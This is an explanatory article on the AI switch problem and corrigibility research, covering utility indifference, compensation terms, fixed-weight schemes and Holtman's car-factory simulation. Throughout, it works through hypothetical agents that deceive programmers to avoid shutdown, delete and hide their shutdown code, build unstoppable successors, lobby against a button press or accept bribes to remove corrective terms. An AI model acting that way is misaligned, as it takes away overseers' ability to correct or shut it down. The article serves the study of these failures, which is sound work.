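# The switch problem: designing an agent whose goal can be changed by a button it has no reason to control

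## What the switch problem asks, and why simply joining two goals fails

The switch problem, studied in decision theory and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), is to design an agent that pursues one goal until somebody presses a button and a different goal afterwards. The agent must keep this arrangement even when it could undo it, and it must have no reason to press the button, block it or manipulate the people who control it. In the usual example, the button is an off-switch, and the agent does its normal work until the button is pressed, then shuts itself down safely. The name comes from *Utility indifference*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) stated the off-switch version mathematically in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers'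 attempts to correct it or shut it down, and they looked for a utility function that would make an agent corrigible with respect to a single button.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent can rarely be sure which outcome an action will bring. So for each action it multiplies the number of every outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest total. The total is the action's expected utility. (To write that such an agent "wants" something is shorthand: the thing raises its expected utility.)

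An agent that can choose between an even chance of 10 or 0 and a certain 4 will gamble, because the gamble has an expected utility of 5. If its designers add 100 to every outcome, the totals become 105 and 104, and the agent still gambles. Adding the same constant to every outcome never changes a choice, and neither does multiplying the whole utility function by a positive number. But adding 100 to the certain 4 alone would reverse the choice. Much of the switch problem arises because adding a constant to only some outcomes can change what the agent chooses.

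### Why the agent must want the switch

The obvious way to build an off-switch is to write a shutdown routine into the agent's code and leave its goal alone. This works for a simple program, but Soares and colleagues point out that a more capable agent could consider disabling the routine, guarding the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

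Suppose the agent's goal is to make paperclips. Even with no independent drive to survive, it has a reason to avoid shutdown because it predicts that a switched-off machine makes fewer paperclips. If it expects to make 1,000 more while running and none after a shutdown, and puts the chance of a button press at 10 percent, then it expects to lose 100 paperclips by keeping the shutdown routine. Deleting a few lines of code takes almost no effort, so the agent will delete the routine once it can edit itself. It may also try to hide the deletion, since programmers who noticed would put the routine back.

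This agent lacks what Arbital calls reflective consistency. A reflectively consistent agent does not want to rewrite its own code or goals when it gets the chance. An agent has this property if its code is well suited to its explicit goal. Here the designers changed what the code does but not the goal, so the two no longer match, and a capable agent will undo the change to make them match again. The remedy is to change the goal too, so that the agent approves of the shutdown routine and would write it itself if it found that its code had none.

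The new goal has to combine two others. Yudkowsky, in *Meta-utility function*, uses that term for a preference structure that combines several simple utility functions, such as one that applies before a button press and one that applies after it. Here the parts are a normal utility function, U_N, which describes the agent's ordinary work, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which favours stopping safely. U_N is only the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want. Soares and colleagues treat it as untrusted, which is why there is a button.

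### Three demands and five desiderata

Arbital's statement of the problem contains three demands, which overlap a good deal with the 2015 paper's five desiderata for the combined utility function.

| Soares and colleagues | Arbital |
|---|---|
| 1. After a press, the agent has reason to shut down. | No separate demand; this is part of what the switch does. |
| 2. The agent has no reason to prevent a press. | The agent does not try to prevent a press. |
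| 3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press. | The agent does not try to cause a press. |
| 4. The agent has reason to build subagents and successors only so far as they obey shutdown commands too. | The agent wants to preserve the button and the switching behaviour, even if it can modify itself. |
| 5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N. | No separate demand; this is part of what the switch does. |

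The two conditions in the fourth row are worded differently but are nearly equivalent. A successor is any agent or subsystem that the first agent builds or turns itself into, so an agent that rewrites its own code is making a successor. The fifth desideratum is needed because, without it, a useless agent that cared about nothing before it was asked to shut down, and then shut down, would satisfy all the others.

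Both lists are narrower than corrigibility as a whole. Soares and colleagues also expect a corrigible agent to repair a broken safety measure, or at least tell the programmers about it, but none of their five desiderata covers this. Both lists also assume a satisfactory U_S, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building when the signal comes might endanger people nearby if it dropped control of the heavy machinery at once. If it took the building down first, parts of the agent would have to keep running for hours or days. The switch problem excludes these issues and covers only how to get from one utility function to the other.

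### The plain combination and its two failures

The most direct way to join the two functions is this:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button  
U = U_S if somebody presses it

After a press, only U_S counts, so the agent shuts down willingly. The problem arises earlier, while the agent can still affect whether the button is pressed.

Soares and colleagues study this in a three-step model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The agent's first action can change both the value of its normal work and the probability of a press. In the simplest version, U_S assigns one fixed value to shutting down after a press and a lower fixed value to doing anything else. An agent with only U_S would make the same choices whatever the two values were, as long as shutdown had the higher one. When U_S is combined with U_N, the size of the shutdown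 value matters because the agent weighs it against the values in U_N.

Theorem 1 concerns an action that does some damage to normal work and makes a press less likely. There is a threshold such that, if shutdown is worth less than the threshold, the agent prefers this action to leaving the button alone. Let normal work be worth 10 and the chance of a press be 0.5. By deceiving the programmers, at a cost of 1, the agent can cut that chance to 0.1. If shutdown is worth 0, the sums are:

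Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5  
Deceive the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1

So the agent deceives them. The proof of the theorem supplies the threshold. Start from the value of normal work after the manipulation, which is 9. Multiply the cost of manipulating by the original chance of no press, divide by the amount that manipulation adds to that chance, and subtract the result:

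9 − (1 × 0.5) ÷ 0.4 = 7.75

At 7.75 the two options tie, and above it this particular deception no longer pays.

Making shutdown more attractive runs into Theorem 2, the mirror image. Let shutdown be worth 30, and let the agent have some way of raising the chance of a press to 0.9, again at a cost of 1:

Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20  
Bring about a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.9

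Soares and colleagues regard this as potentially very dangerous. An agent that cannot reach its own button may do harm on purpose so that the programmers will press it, even though they installed the button as a defence against bad behaviour.

With these figures, causing a press is worthwhile only when shutdown is worth more than 10.25, so there is a safe band between 7.75 and 10.25 where the agent has no reason to cause or prevent one. If manipulation loses the agent 0.1 units of utility instead of 1, the band narrows to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that the less utility manipulation loses the agent, the closer the value of shutdown must be to the utility available without a press. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to manipulate that lose it less utility, so the band would be narrowest for the most worrying agents.

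The theorems do not define manipulation. An agent might spend extra effort on making a new subagent corrigible, and this might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button. That action has a cost and lowers the chance of a press, but it is not sinister. The theorems need only the weaker claim that some manipulative actions have these two features.

The results also apply to cases without buttons, as *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* shows with a casino. A gambler who faces a fair coin toss for $100 or $10 expects $55. If the casino offers to raise the chance of the larger prize to 75 percent but cut that prize to $90, the expectation rises to $70, and the gambler should accept. In a second game, a red box and a blue box each hold $100, and the coin toss determines which one the gambler gets. Raising the chance of red to 75 percent in exchange for removing $10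 from the blue box lowers the expectation from $100 to $97.50. The gambler should never pay to influence the coin when the prizes are equal.

### Why no constant keeps the balance

That suggests setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10. Soares and colleagues do the equivalent in their simplest model, setting it to the most that U_N can offer if nobody presses the button. The designers in that model know this maximum in advance, but for a real agent they would have to predict, while still building it, the value of the best plan it will ever find.

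Even a correct figure for the value of shutdown becomes wrong when the agent's prospects change. Suppose shutdown is worth 10, and the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of its normal work to 100. Leaving the button alone yields 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. Deceiving the programmers, which still lowers the value of normal work by 1, yields 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 10 = 90.1. If the value of normal work instead falls to 2, leaving the button alone yields 6, while causing a press, which also lowers that value by 1, yields 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1. The agent therefore resists shutdown after good luck and seeks it after bad luck, although its utility function has not changed.

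Thornley (2025) makes the same point in terms of an agent's short and long lives. Suppose the agent has no preference between some short life and some long one. Under the conditions of the theorems, making the short life even slightly worse, or the long one even slightly better, makes the agent prefer the long one. This kind of indifference is fragile, and ordinary events keep breaking it.

A fixed reward for shutting down also fails to account for successors. If U_S depends only on the agent's last action, an agent whose original hardware stops on command gets the full reward, even if it has already built a copy of itself that nobody can stop. U_S must therefore also depend on what the agent did before the press, which makes its value vary too. Whatever balances the two halves must then change with the agent's prospects. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong first proposed in 2010,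 is meant to do this with a compensation term, an amount added to U_S after a press.

### A small model, and an objection to it

On Arbital, the switch problem appears as a small case of value learning, in which an agent gets its goals from evidence about what people want. A button press is about the simplest evidence possible. A value-learning agent would have to let far more complicated observations change its utility function, and each creates the same incentive problem. If one answer from the programmers would leave the agent with more expected utility than another, it has a reason to obtain that answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, attributes this problem to a difference between learning values and learning facts. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to adopt new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process.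 He reports a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but acknowledges that this class may be too restrictive.

The switch problem is a small case of corrigibility. Avoiding shutdown helps an agent achieve almost any goal, and so do many other things its programmers don't want it to do. If researchers could remove the incentive to control one button, they might learn something about removing the incentives for these other behaviors.

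A commenter on the Arbital page said the stated reason for studying corrigibility was a hunch that it should follow from some kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet knows how to model. The commenter objected that utility indifference, however well it works, treats only some of the symptoms of lacking that humility. The commenter saw two more natural routes to a switch, which were a principled treatment of uncertainty about values and an agent that adopts its users' own preferences about shutdown and self-modification. The commenter thought both would probably work if the rest of the AI control problem could be solved.

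Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as incomplete and possibly mistaken even in the calculations it is surest of. Soares and colleagues would also like a system that understands it may be flawed, but they were "not even close" to being able to formalise one. They chose to study shutdown because it is a crude form of correction that already produces the bad incentives, in a setting small enough for proofs. They did not expect to attach their shutdown buttons to real agents, and they thought the eventual theory of corrigible reasoning would probably look nothing like a way of combining U_N and U_S.

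Soares and colleagues also doubted that uncertainty about its goal would make an agent humble enough to accept correction. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the idea's appeal with a programmer who seals a utility function in an envelope and tells the AI to maximise whatever is written inside. The AI guesses paperclips, the programmer tells it that the guess is wrong, and it stops. But somebody has to specify how the AI should work out what the envelope contains, and that specification can also be wrong. In Soares and colleagues' example, the programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, trusting that they can always stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it investigates. It still resists anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it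 drugging people, because their protest does not address the mistaken part of its goal. In Arbital's harsher version, a sufficiently advanced agent takes the programmers apart to learn everything about them, updates on the results, and continues with its plan.

These examples count against simple uncertainty, and the commenter had asked for a principled treatment, so the objection holds in part. But it depends heavily on the proviso that the rest of the control problem is solved, and a large part of that problem is giving a correct account of how an agent should learn what people value. Soares and colleagues also criticise other proposals for treating symptoms. They reject penalties for deception because a penalised agent still has a motive to deceive and will search for methods that the penalty does not cover. They write that designers who find that their toaster burns the bread should not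 add a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. By that standard, a scheme for the switch has to leave the agent with no motive to touch the button.

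## Utility indifference, 2010 to 2015: compensating the agent for the change

Armstrong introduced the idea in *Utility indifference* (2010), a five-page report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his example, a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest sign that it is turning against people. A capable AI will foresee this, so before doing anything suspicious it will try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful rebellion, seizing the detonator would only add steps that could go wrong. The AI would rebel without seizing it, and the person could still blow the AI up.

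Armstrong's scheme is for designers who can edit the AI's utility function, u, but do not understand it well enough to find out how much the AI values a successful rebellion. Designers who knew that value could simply give an explosion the same value, but Armstrong remarks that they would do better to set the value of rebellion to zero or minus infinity.

It relies on a chance event, X, inside the detonator. If X = 1, which is nearly certain, the explosives go off. If X = 0, they fail. Take all the possible worlds that have the same history up to the moment of X, and call this group E. The worlds in E where X = 1 form E1, and the rest form E0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of the two parts, weighted by probability. The new utility function, v, is the same as u except in worlds where X = 1. There it is

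v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

If the AI's expected utility is 50 when the explosives fail and 2 when they go off, utility indifference adds 48 to the utility of every world with an explosion. The average for those worlds rises to 50, and their ranking stays the same because each gains the same amount.

The proof of indifference has two steps. First, the average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is U(E0), and v has the same average over E0. Second, nothing the AI learns before X can change this equality. The worlds in a group are indistinguishable until X happens, so earlier evidence rules out either the whole group or none of it. So the AI makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of an explosion.

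Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement for X, partly because its probability would stay constant. With a more predictable event, the AI might work out in advance that X could not be 0. It would then have to average utility over a set of impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. A random event in the wiring is also easy to define. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) recalls an alternative suggestion to make the AI believe that nobody would ever push the button. He objects that "never pushing the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that giving a potential superintelligence a false belief could be dangerous.

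### Early objections

A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the idea by imagining being indifferent to death, buying a lottery ticket and arranging to die if it lost. The buyer would survive only by winning, so if dying counts for as much as surviving, the plan seems to be worth as much as a winning ticket. Armstrong replied that his scheme equates only worlds with the same history up to X. By the time the detonator works or fails, the ticket has already lost in both worlds, so the buyer gets only the value of having lost. The commenter accepted this.

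Another commenter observed that the modified AI would act as if certain the explosives would fail, and Armstrong agreed. But such an AI would still have a reason to hide its plans, since an alarmed observer might cut the power or press some other button. It could appear cooperative until it was strong enough to survive every countermeasure it took into account. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference, though the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time.

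His report also warns about AIs that redesign themselves. He expected an indifferent AI to replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, unless it had some special reason not to, such as another agent threatening to blow up indifferent AIs. But he did not think this was guaranteed. The AI might also make rebellion more attractive in worlds where X never happens, which would defeat the purpose. Indifference also gives the AI no reason to look after the button, so it might dismantle the apparatus for raw materials.

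### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues adapted the scheme to their three-step model, but left out the random event and compared a press directly with no press. Writing a1 for the agent's first action, their utility function is:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button  
U = U_S + f(a1) if somebody presses it

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The first expression in square brackets is the utility the agent expects from normal work if it takes action a1 and nobody presses the button. The second is the utility it expects under U_S if it takes a1 and somebody presses it. The compensation term f(a1) is the first minus the second, so it makes up for what the agent loses when it switches from normal work to U_S. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown 3, the term is 7, and the agent expects 10 whether or not somebody presses the button. If a lottery win raises the value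 of normal work to 100, the term rises to 97, and the designers do not have to predict these figures.

The agent can calculate f without circularity, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. Because f depends only on the first action, by the time of the second it is the same constant for every option and cannot affect the choice. After a press, the agent will therefore do whatever is best under U_S alone, and it can work that out before calculating f.

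Theorem 3 follows directly: an agent that sees a press behaves exactly like an agent with only U_S, so it shuts down. Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Adding f makes the expected utility after a press equal to E[U_N | no press; a1], which is also the expected utility without one. An average of two equal numbers is the same whatever their weights, so the probability of a press drops out. In the earlier example, where deception cost 1 and cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, the sums become:

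Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10  
Deceive the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9

The agent will not give up even a little normal utility to make a press more or less likely. By Theorem 5, it chooses its first action exactly as a U_N agent would if that agent were sure no press was coming, and if none comes, it continues as a U_N agent. Its beliefs remain accurate, and it may fully expect a press, but that expectation does not affect what it does.

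### Why the agent neglects its successors

An agent that acts as if nobody will press the button has no reason to prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues imagine it starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button, but this would take a little extra time and computing power. Suppose it has these two options:

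| First action | Value under U_N with no press | Value under U_S after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that obeys the button | 10 | 100 | −90 | 10 |
| Write software that ignores it | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. This is a disaster under U_S, but the compensation rises to cover the whole loss, so the agent gains 0.01 whether or not anybody presses the button. In general, the agent prefers the action that is better under U_N, however small its advantage there and however large the damage under U_S (Theorem 6).

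This defeats the demand that successors remain stoppable, and a harsher U_S would not help. The agent doesn't want to remove the shutdown behaviour for its own sake, but it will drop it for even a slight convenience. In 2010 Armstrong had worried that an AI might have special reasons to abandon indifference, such as threats from other agents, but here a small saving in programming time is reason enough.

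Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their desiderata. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser before a press cannot also spend effort on keeping itself stoppable, because a true U_N maximiser would not. They ask how much time and effort the agent should spend on this but do not give a figure. Unlimited effort would be a bad answer, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

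### Managing the news

The second failure needs only a coin. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails nothing. The agent can simply watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. By Theorem 4, it compares the two plans by their value under U_N given that nobody presses the button:

Watch the toss: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5  
Build the arm: 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

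Once the arm is in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values normal work without a press at 10. When the coin lands tails and the arm shuts the agent down, f gives it the same 10. The coin is still fair, and the arm's only real effect is an even chance that the agent shuts itself down. Theorem 4 does not rule this out, because it covers only sacrificing utility to change the chance of a press, whereas the arm raises the quantity that the agent maximises.

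The lottery objection from LessWrong succeeds here. It failed against Armstrong's original scheme because that scheme compared worlds in which the ticket had already lost. Soares and colleagues instead compare worlds where the button is pressed with worlds where it is not, and the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed whenever it is unlucky. The agent may therefore take wild gambles, however unlikely the winning outcome is, and have itself shut down in all but the best cases.

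An agent that cannot reach the button could again do harm to get it pressed, this time by committing itself in advance to do harm whenever events disappoint it. The same failure can also give the agent a reason to prevent presses. If the programmers tend to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change the programmers so that they don't.

Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this failure. One later repair calculates the compensation separately for each observation. They expected the neglect of successors to be harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation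 itself.

### The minus sign

Arbital gives a more general diagnosis of the successor failure, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Its advice is to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." Its compensation is the best expected utility the agent could get under U_N minus the best it could get under U_S. Armstrong's report uses averages over worlds with a shared history instead of these maxima, but the argument depends only on the minus sign before the second term.

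The trouble appears when the agent makes a series of choices and its prospects change between them. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and shutdown 100, so the compensation is −90. If the agent judges all its possible futures by this figure, it does care about remaining stoppable, because the compensation no longer offsets a disaster under U_S. But it may later win a lottery that makes normal work worth 100. By today's figure, a press after the win would leave it with 100 − 90 = 10 instead of 100, so today's agent would want its future self to resist. Its future self, however, will recalculate the compensation as zero and be indifferent. Today's agent therefore has a reason to stop the recalculation if it can edit its own code.

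The designers can avoid this by building the future recalculations into the utility function, so that the agent judges each future by the compensation it will use there. But then anything that harms its prospects under U_S also raises its compensation, and the agent behaves as if U_N were its whole utility function. It will not keep its shutdown function when it modifies itself. Theorem 6 covers this second case in the three-step model.

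### Armstrong's 2015 variant

Armstrong's next version kept the random event. He had set out the reasoning in a 2014 post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, which treats a change of values as something an agent can be compensated for. Suppose a donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a donation to Oxfam is worth a tenth as much. Someone who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam can give £9 a day to the malaria charity in return, which leaves the donor no better or worse off. Designers who choose an agent's utility function can compensate it directly in utility.

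In the 2015 paper, the signal to change goals passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility function changes from U_N to

U_S − E[U_S | the change goes through] + E[U_N | the change fails]

along with any constants left over from earlier changes, so the agent can go through a whole series of them. It accepts only changes made in the prescribed way and should still resist others. Armstrong's Theorem 4.1 is that the agent purely maximises its old function before the change and its new one afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

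This fixes the coin-and-arm failure. If the arm sends the signal when the coin lands tails, the agent's compensation is the value of normal work in a world where the signal was sent but failed. The coin is still tails in that world, so the compensation brings the agent's total value to 0, and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, credit his version with averting the successor failure instead. Armstrong's paper does not support this. His formula subtracts the expected value of U_S just as f does, and he proves that the agent is indifferent between actions that affect only its future utility function. The agent would still choose 10.01 and a disaster over 10 and a safe stop. He writes that it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though possibly an undesirable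 one. In a footnote, he lists subagents without the switch among the remaining issues, which he says only "may be resolvable with a small tweak".

The agent also acts as if an almost certain event will not happen. Suppose it can gain 5 units of U_N now or 8 next week, and it knows that its goal will change in the meantime. It waits for the 8, but by next week it no longer cares about U_N, so it collects neither. It can lose more by betting on the random process: once the signal is on its way, it would accept a bet that gains 1 if the change fails and loses 1,000 if the change goes through, because it counts only the case where the change fails.

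A further weakness concerns the button itself. In *All the indifference designs*, a 2017 review of these schemes, Armstrong credits Yudkowsky and Jessica Taylor with clarifying that his random event leads to the wrong comparison. The agent should weigh a press against no press. Instead, its compensation comes from a world where people pressed the button and nothing happened, and people who have just watched their off-switch fail may behave very differently from people who never reached for it. Suppose normal work is worth 10 if nobody presses, but only 6 after a failed press, because the programmers start looking for another way to stop the agent. With the same deception as before, the sums are:

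Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8  
Deceive the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6

Armstrong's proof of indifference assumes that influencing the change does not affect the old utility function. Here it does, so the agent again has a reason to deceive the programmers.

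## Repairs proposed from 2014 to 2019: fixed weights and imagined button presses

The compensation term makes the agent neglect its successors because it puts a minus sign in front of U_S. One repair drops compensation altogether and has the agent count both goals all the time, in proportions that none of its actions can change. In Arbital's example, the agent rates an action a like this until somebody presses the button:

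Value of a = 0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

The agent behaves as if the chance of a press were 25 percent whatever it did, so it gains nothing by changing the real chance. It also prepares for shutdown, because damage under U_S now lowers its total. For the two kinds of software in the construction example, the sums are now:

Obey the button: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 32.5  
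Ignore the button: 0.75 × 10.01 + 0.25 × (−1,000) ≈ −242.5

The scheme fails because the agent can still manage the news. Suppose it buys a lottery ticket and commits to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so E[U_N | no press] becomes the value of a win. The agent acts as if the ticket had a 75 percent chance of winning, when it has only made its own shutdown almost certain. In an example from Arbital, an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting Earth, and the agent calculates that committing to press the button if the asteroid hits cuts that chance to 25 percent.

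In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Armstrong tried a less arbitrary weight. He used the probability that the button would be pressed if the agent followed a default policy, separate from the actions it is choosing between. A commenter objected that the default might be unrealistic. If the default is to act at random, and random actions never lead to a press, the agent will be sure that no press is coming and won't look at the button. Three years later, another commenter showed that the lottery trick works here too.

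### Stable actions

Chris Olah, an AI researcher, and Taylor tried to make the weight match reality. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the agent still treats the chance of a press as fixed while it compares actions, but the figure must be the chance that its chosen action actually produces. An action is stable if it is still the best one at that figure. Their example has four actions:

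| Action | What happens to the button | Value if unpressed | Value if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody presses it | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The agent presses it | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 9 | 0 |

None of the four is stable. If the agent assumes that people will press the button, its best action is to shut down at once, but then nobody presses. If it assumes that nobody will press, its best action is to make 10 paperclips, but then people do press, which returns the search to the first case.

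Olah and Taylor avoid the circularity by letting the agent choose at random. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool of game theory, guarantees that some mixture of actions is stable. In this example, the stable mixture is an even chance of shutting down at once or making 10 paperclips, and the agent values either action at 0.5 × 10 = 5. The actual value is 0 in both cases, because the agent either stops when nobody has asked it to or makes paperclips when people want it to stop. A commenter found a similar gap in a ten-step version of the game, where the agent expected about 5.6 but got about 1.1.

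### Compensation for each observation

Another line of repair kept the compensation and changed what it depends on. It began in October 2014 in the comments on *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, a post by So8res (2014) on LessWrong. So8res is Nate Soares's username, and the post announced the corrigibility paper. A commenter called Karl proposed working out the compensation separately for each thing the agent might observe. Karl wrote the two cases the wrong way round. Put right, the formula is:

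U = U_N if nobody presses the button  
U = U_S − max U_S + max U_N if somebody presses it

Each maximum is the most the agent could still get under that utility function, given its first action and what it has actually observed. After a press, the agent does whatever is best under U_S, so the first two terms cancel, leaving max U_N.

In the example of the coin and the arm that presses the button on tails, the original compensation came from worlds without a press, where the coin had always landed heads. Karl's comes from the toss that the agent has just seen:

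Watch the toss: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5  
Build the arm: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (max U_N after tails, which is 0) = 5

The agent gains nothing from the arm, so it won't build it if doing so uses any resources. In Karl's description, the agent chooses its first action as if it would keep maximising U_N even after the button is pressed, whereas the earlier agent acted as if the button would never be pressed.

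The agent still neglects its successors because the formula continues to subtract U_S. After a press, obedient software gives the agent 100 − 100 + 10 = 10, and disobedient software gives it −1,000 + 1,000 + 10.01 = 10.01, so the agent writes disobedient software.

Armstrong's 2015 scheme also compensates the agent based on how the coin actually fell, but it calculates the amount from a world where a random event blocked the change of goal. Karl's version needs no random event. This makes it clearly simpler in the three-step model, because the agent has only one action left after the press. Over a longer period, both schemes give the agent a reason to prevent a press, because people who saw it ignore one would probably interfere.

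Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible learners (2016) rely on a similar assumption. As Arbital explains, a Q-learning agent rates each state by the best state it could reach next, so interruptions do not lower the rating and the agent does not learn to avoid them. But these agents cannot modify themselves, so the work does not address the requirement that an agent have an incentive to keep its switch.

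### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested a compensation scheme of this kind in a simulator first released in 2019. The simulated agent runs a car factory and can predict its small world perfectly. Each petrol car earns it 2 points before people press the button and loses it 2 points afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. If it does not lobby, people press the button after step 6.

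With no compensation, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power. Once a single round of lobbying could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, the press never came. Holtman could stop the lobbying by raising the reward for an electric car after the press to exactly 2 points. At 1.5 points the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

Holtman then added a balancing term, which the agent receives when people press the button. It equals the value of continuing with the normal reward from that moment, minus the value the agent can earn under the new reward. With this term, the agent stopped lobbying at all five levels of power shown, from 0.2 to 5 steps per round. It built petrol cars for six steps, people pressed the button, and it switched to electric cars.

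The balancing term cannot cancel an incentive that is already in U_N. Holtman gave the agent two extra actions, one that pressed the button and one that disabled it, and varied how they affected that step's output. The agent used neither when they cut output by 1 percent, but when they raised it by 1 percent, it always took one of them and had no preference between the two. Holtman's answer is to make tampering difficult, for example by having the agent keep its normal goal only while a remote centre sends it signed messages. People would stop the agent by ending the messages, and the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key to disable this button.

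The agent with only the balancing term also neglected the future after the press. In one run, it halted production in step 6 to improve its petrol line, although the press came before it could use the improvement. In another, it declined to give up one car to keep its ability to make electric cars, which it was going to need. Holtman fixed this with a second term, a penalty of 10,000 points that applies whenever the agent's prospects under the after-press reward fall below a set level. With this term, the agent gave up the car. Given a choice of assistants to run a second petrol line, it also built one that it could stop.

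Holtman states that the finished design satisfies all five desiderata, but the evidence for the fourth is thin. The penalty works only for harms that the after-press reward measures. That reward counts complete cars, so the agent has no reason to make an assistant stoppable if the assistant builds only petrol engines. Holtman assumes that an advanced agent will want to keep control of its assistants anyway, because it may need them for something else later. That may often be true, but it depends on the agent's circumstances and does not follow from the formula.

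The agent would also give up the balancing term for a small bribe. When a creature in the simulation offered it petrol cars to delete the term, the agent refused four cars but accepted six, then went back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function, the agent required 5,006 cars. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already conceded a related point in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017): an agent that deleted its own corrective reward would expect neither to gain nor to lose by it.

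### Adding the other goal's value

In the 2014 thread, a commenter called lackofcheese tried to make the agent care about shutdown before a press. An early attempt amounted to maximising E[U_N | no press] + E[U_S | press]. Karl replied that this agent would control the button to raise both expectations. It would arrange a press after events that were bad under U_N, and prevent one after events that were bad under U_S.

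The next formula combined a fixed weight, p, with Karl's idea of using the actual observation:

U = (1 − p) × U_N + p × max U_S if nobody presses the button  
U = p × U_S + (1 − p) × max U_N if somebody presses it

In each case the agent's last action affects only one of the two terms, so it follows U_N if nobody has pressed the button and U_S if somebody has. When it chooses its first action, both cases are worth the same total, (1 − p) × max U_N + p × max U_S, so it has no reason to steer towards either. Let p be 0.25 and let shutdown be worth 4 however the coin lands. Heads is then worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 and tails is worth 1. The average is 4.75 with or without the arm.

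The formula has no minus sign, so U_S keeps its influence on the first action. The agent writes the obedient software, with the same scores as under fixed weights, 32.5 against −242.5. If p shrinks towards zero, the concern for shutdown disappears and Karl's version comes back.

So8res restated the idea with a causal intervention, written do(). This is a device from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It means setting a variable in a causal model by hand, so that its usual causes no longer affect it:

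U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)] if nobody presses the button  
U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)] if somebody presses it

After a press, the agent follows U_S and also gets the value U_N would have had if the button had not been pressed and everything earlier had been the same. This design drops the weights because doubling U_S has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to U_N.

So8res thought the method seemed to meet all five desiderata, and mentioned that the paper's authors had already found something similar. That depends on a loose reading of the fifth desideratum, that the agent should otherwise maximise U_N. This agent gives up some U_N before a press so that it can shut down well after one. The amount depends on the scale of U_S.

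lackofcheese saw that no single scale would suit every decision. Suppose the agent concludes that it must take over the world to save it and starts building an army of subagents. So much U_N is at stake that it may decide stoppable subagents are not worth the added risk of failure. Multiplying U_S by a large number would prevent this, but then U_S would swamp U_N in everyday choices. lackofcheese suggested a U_S that penalises large failures far more heavily than small ones, which gives more work to a function that nobody yet knew how to write.

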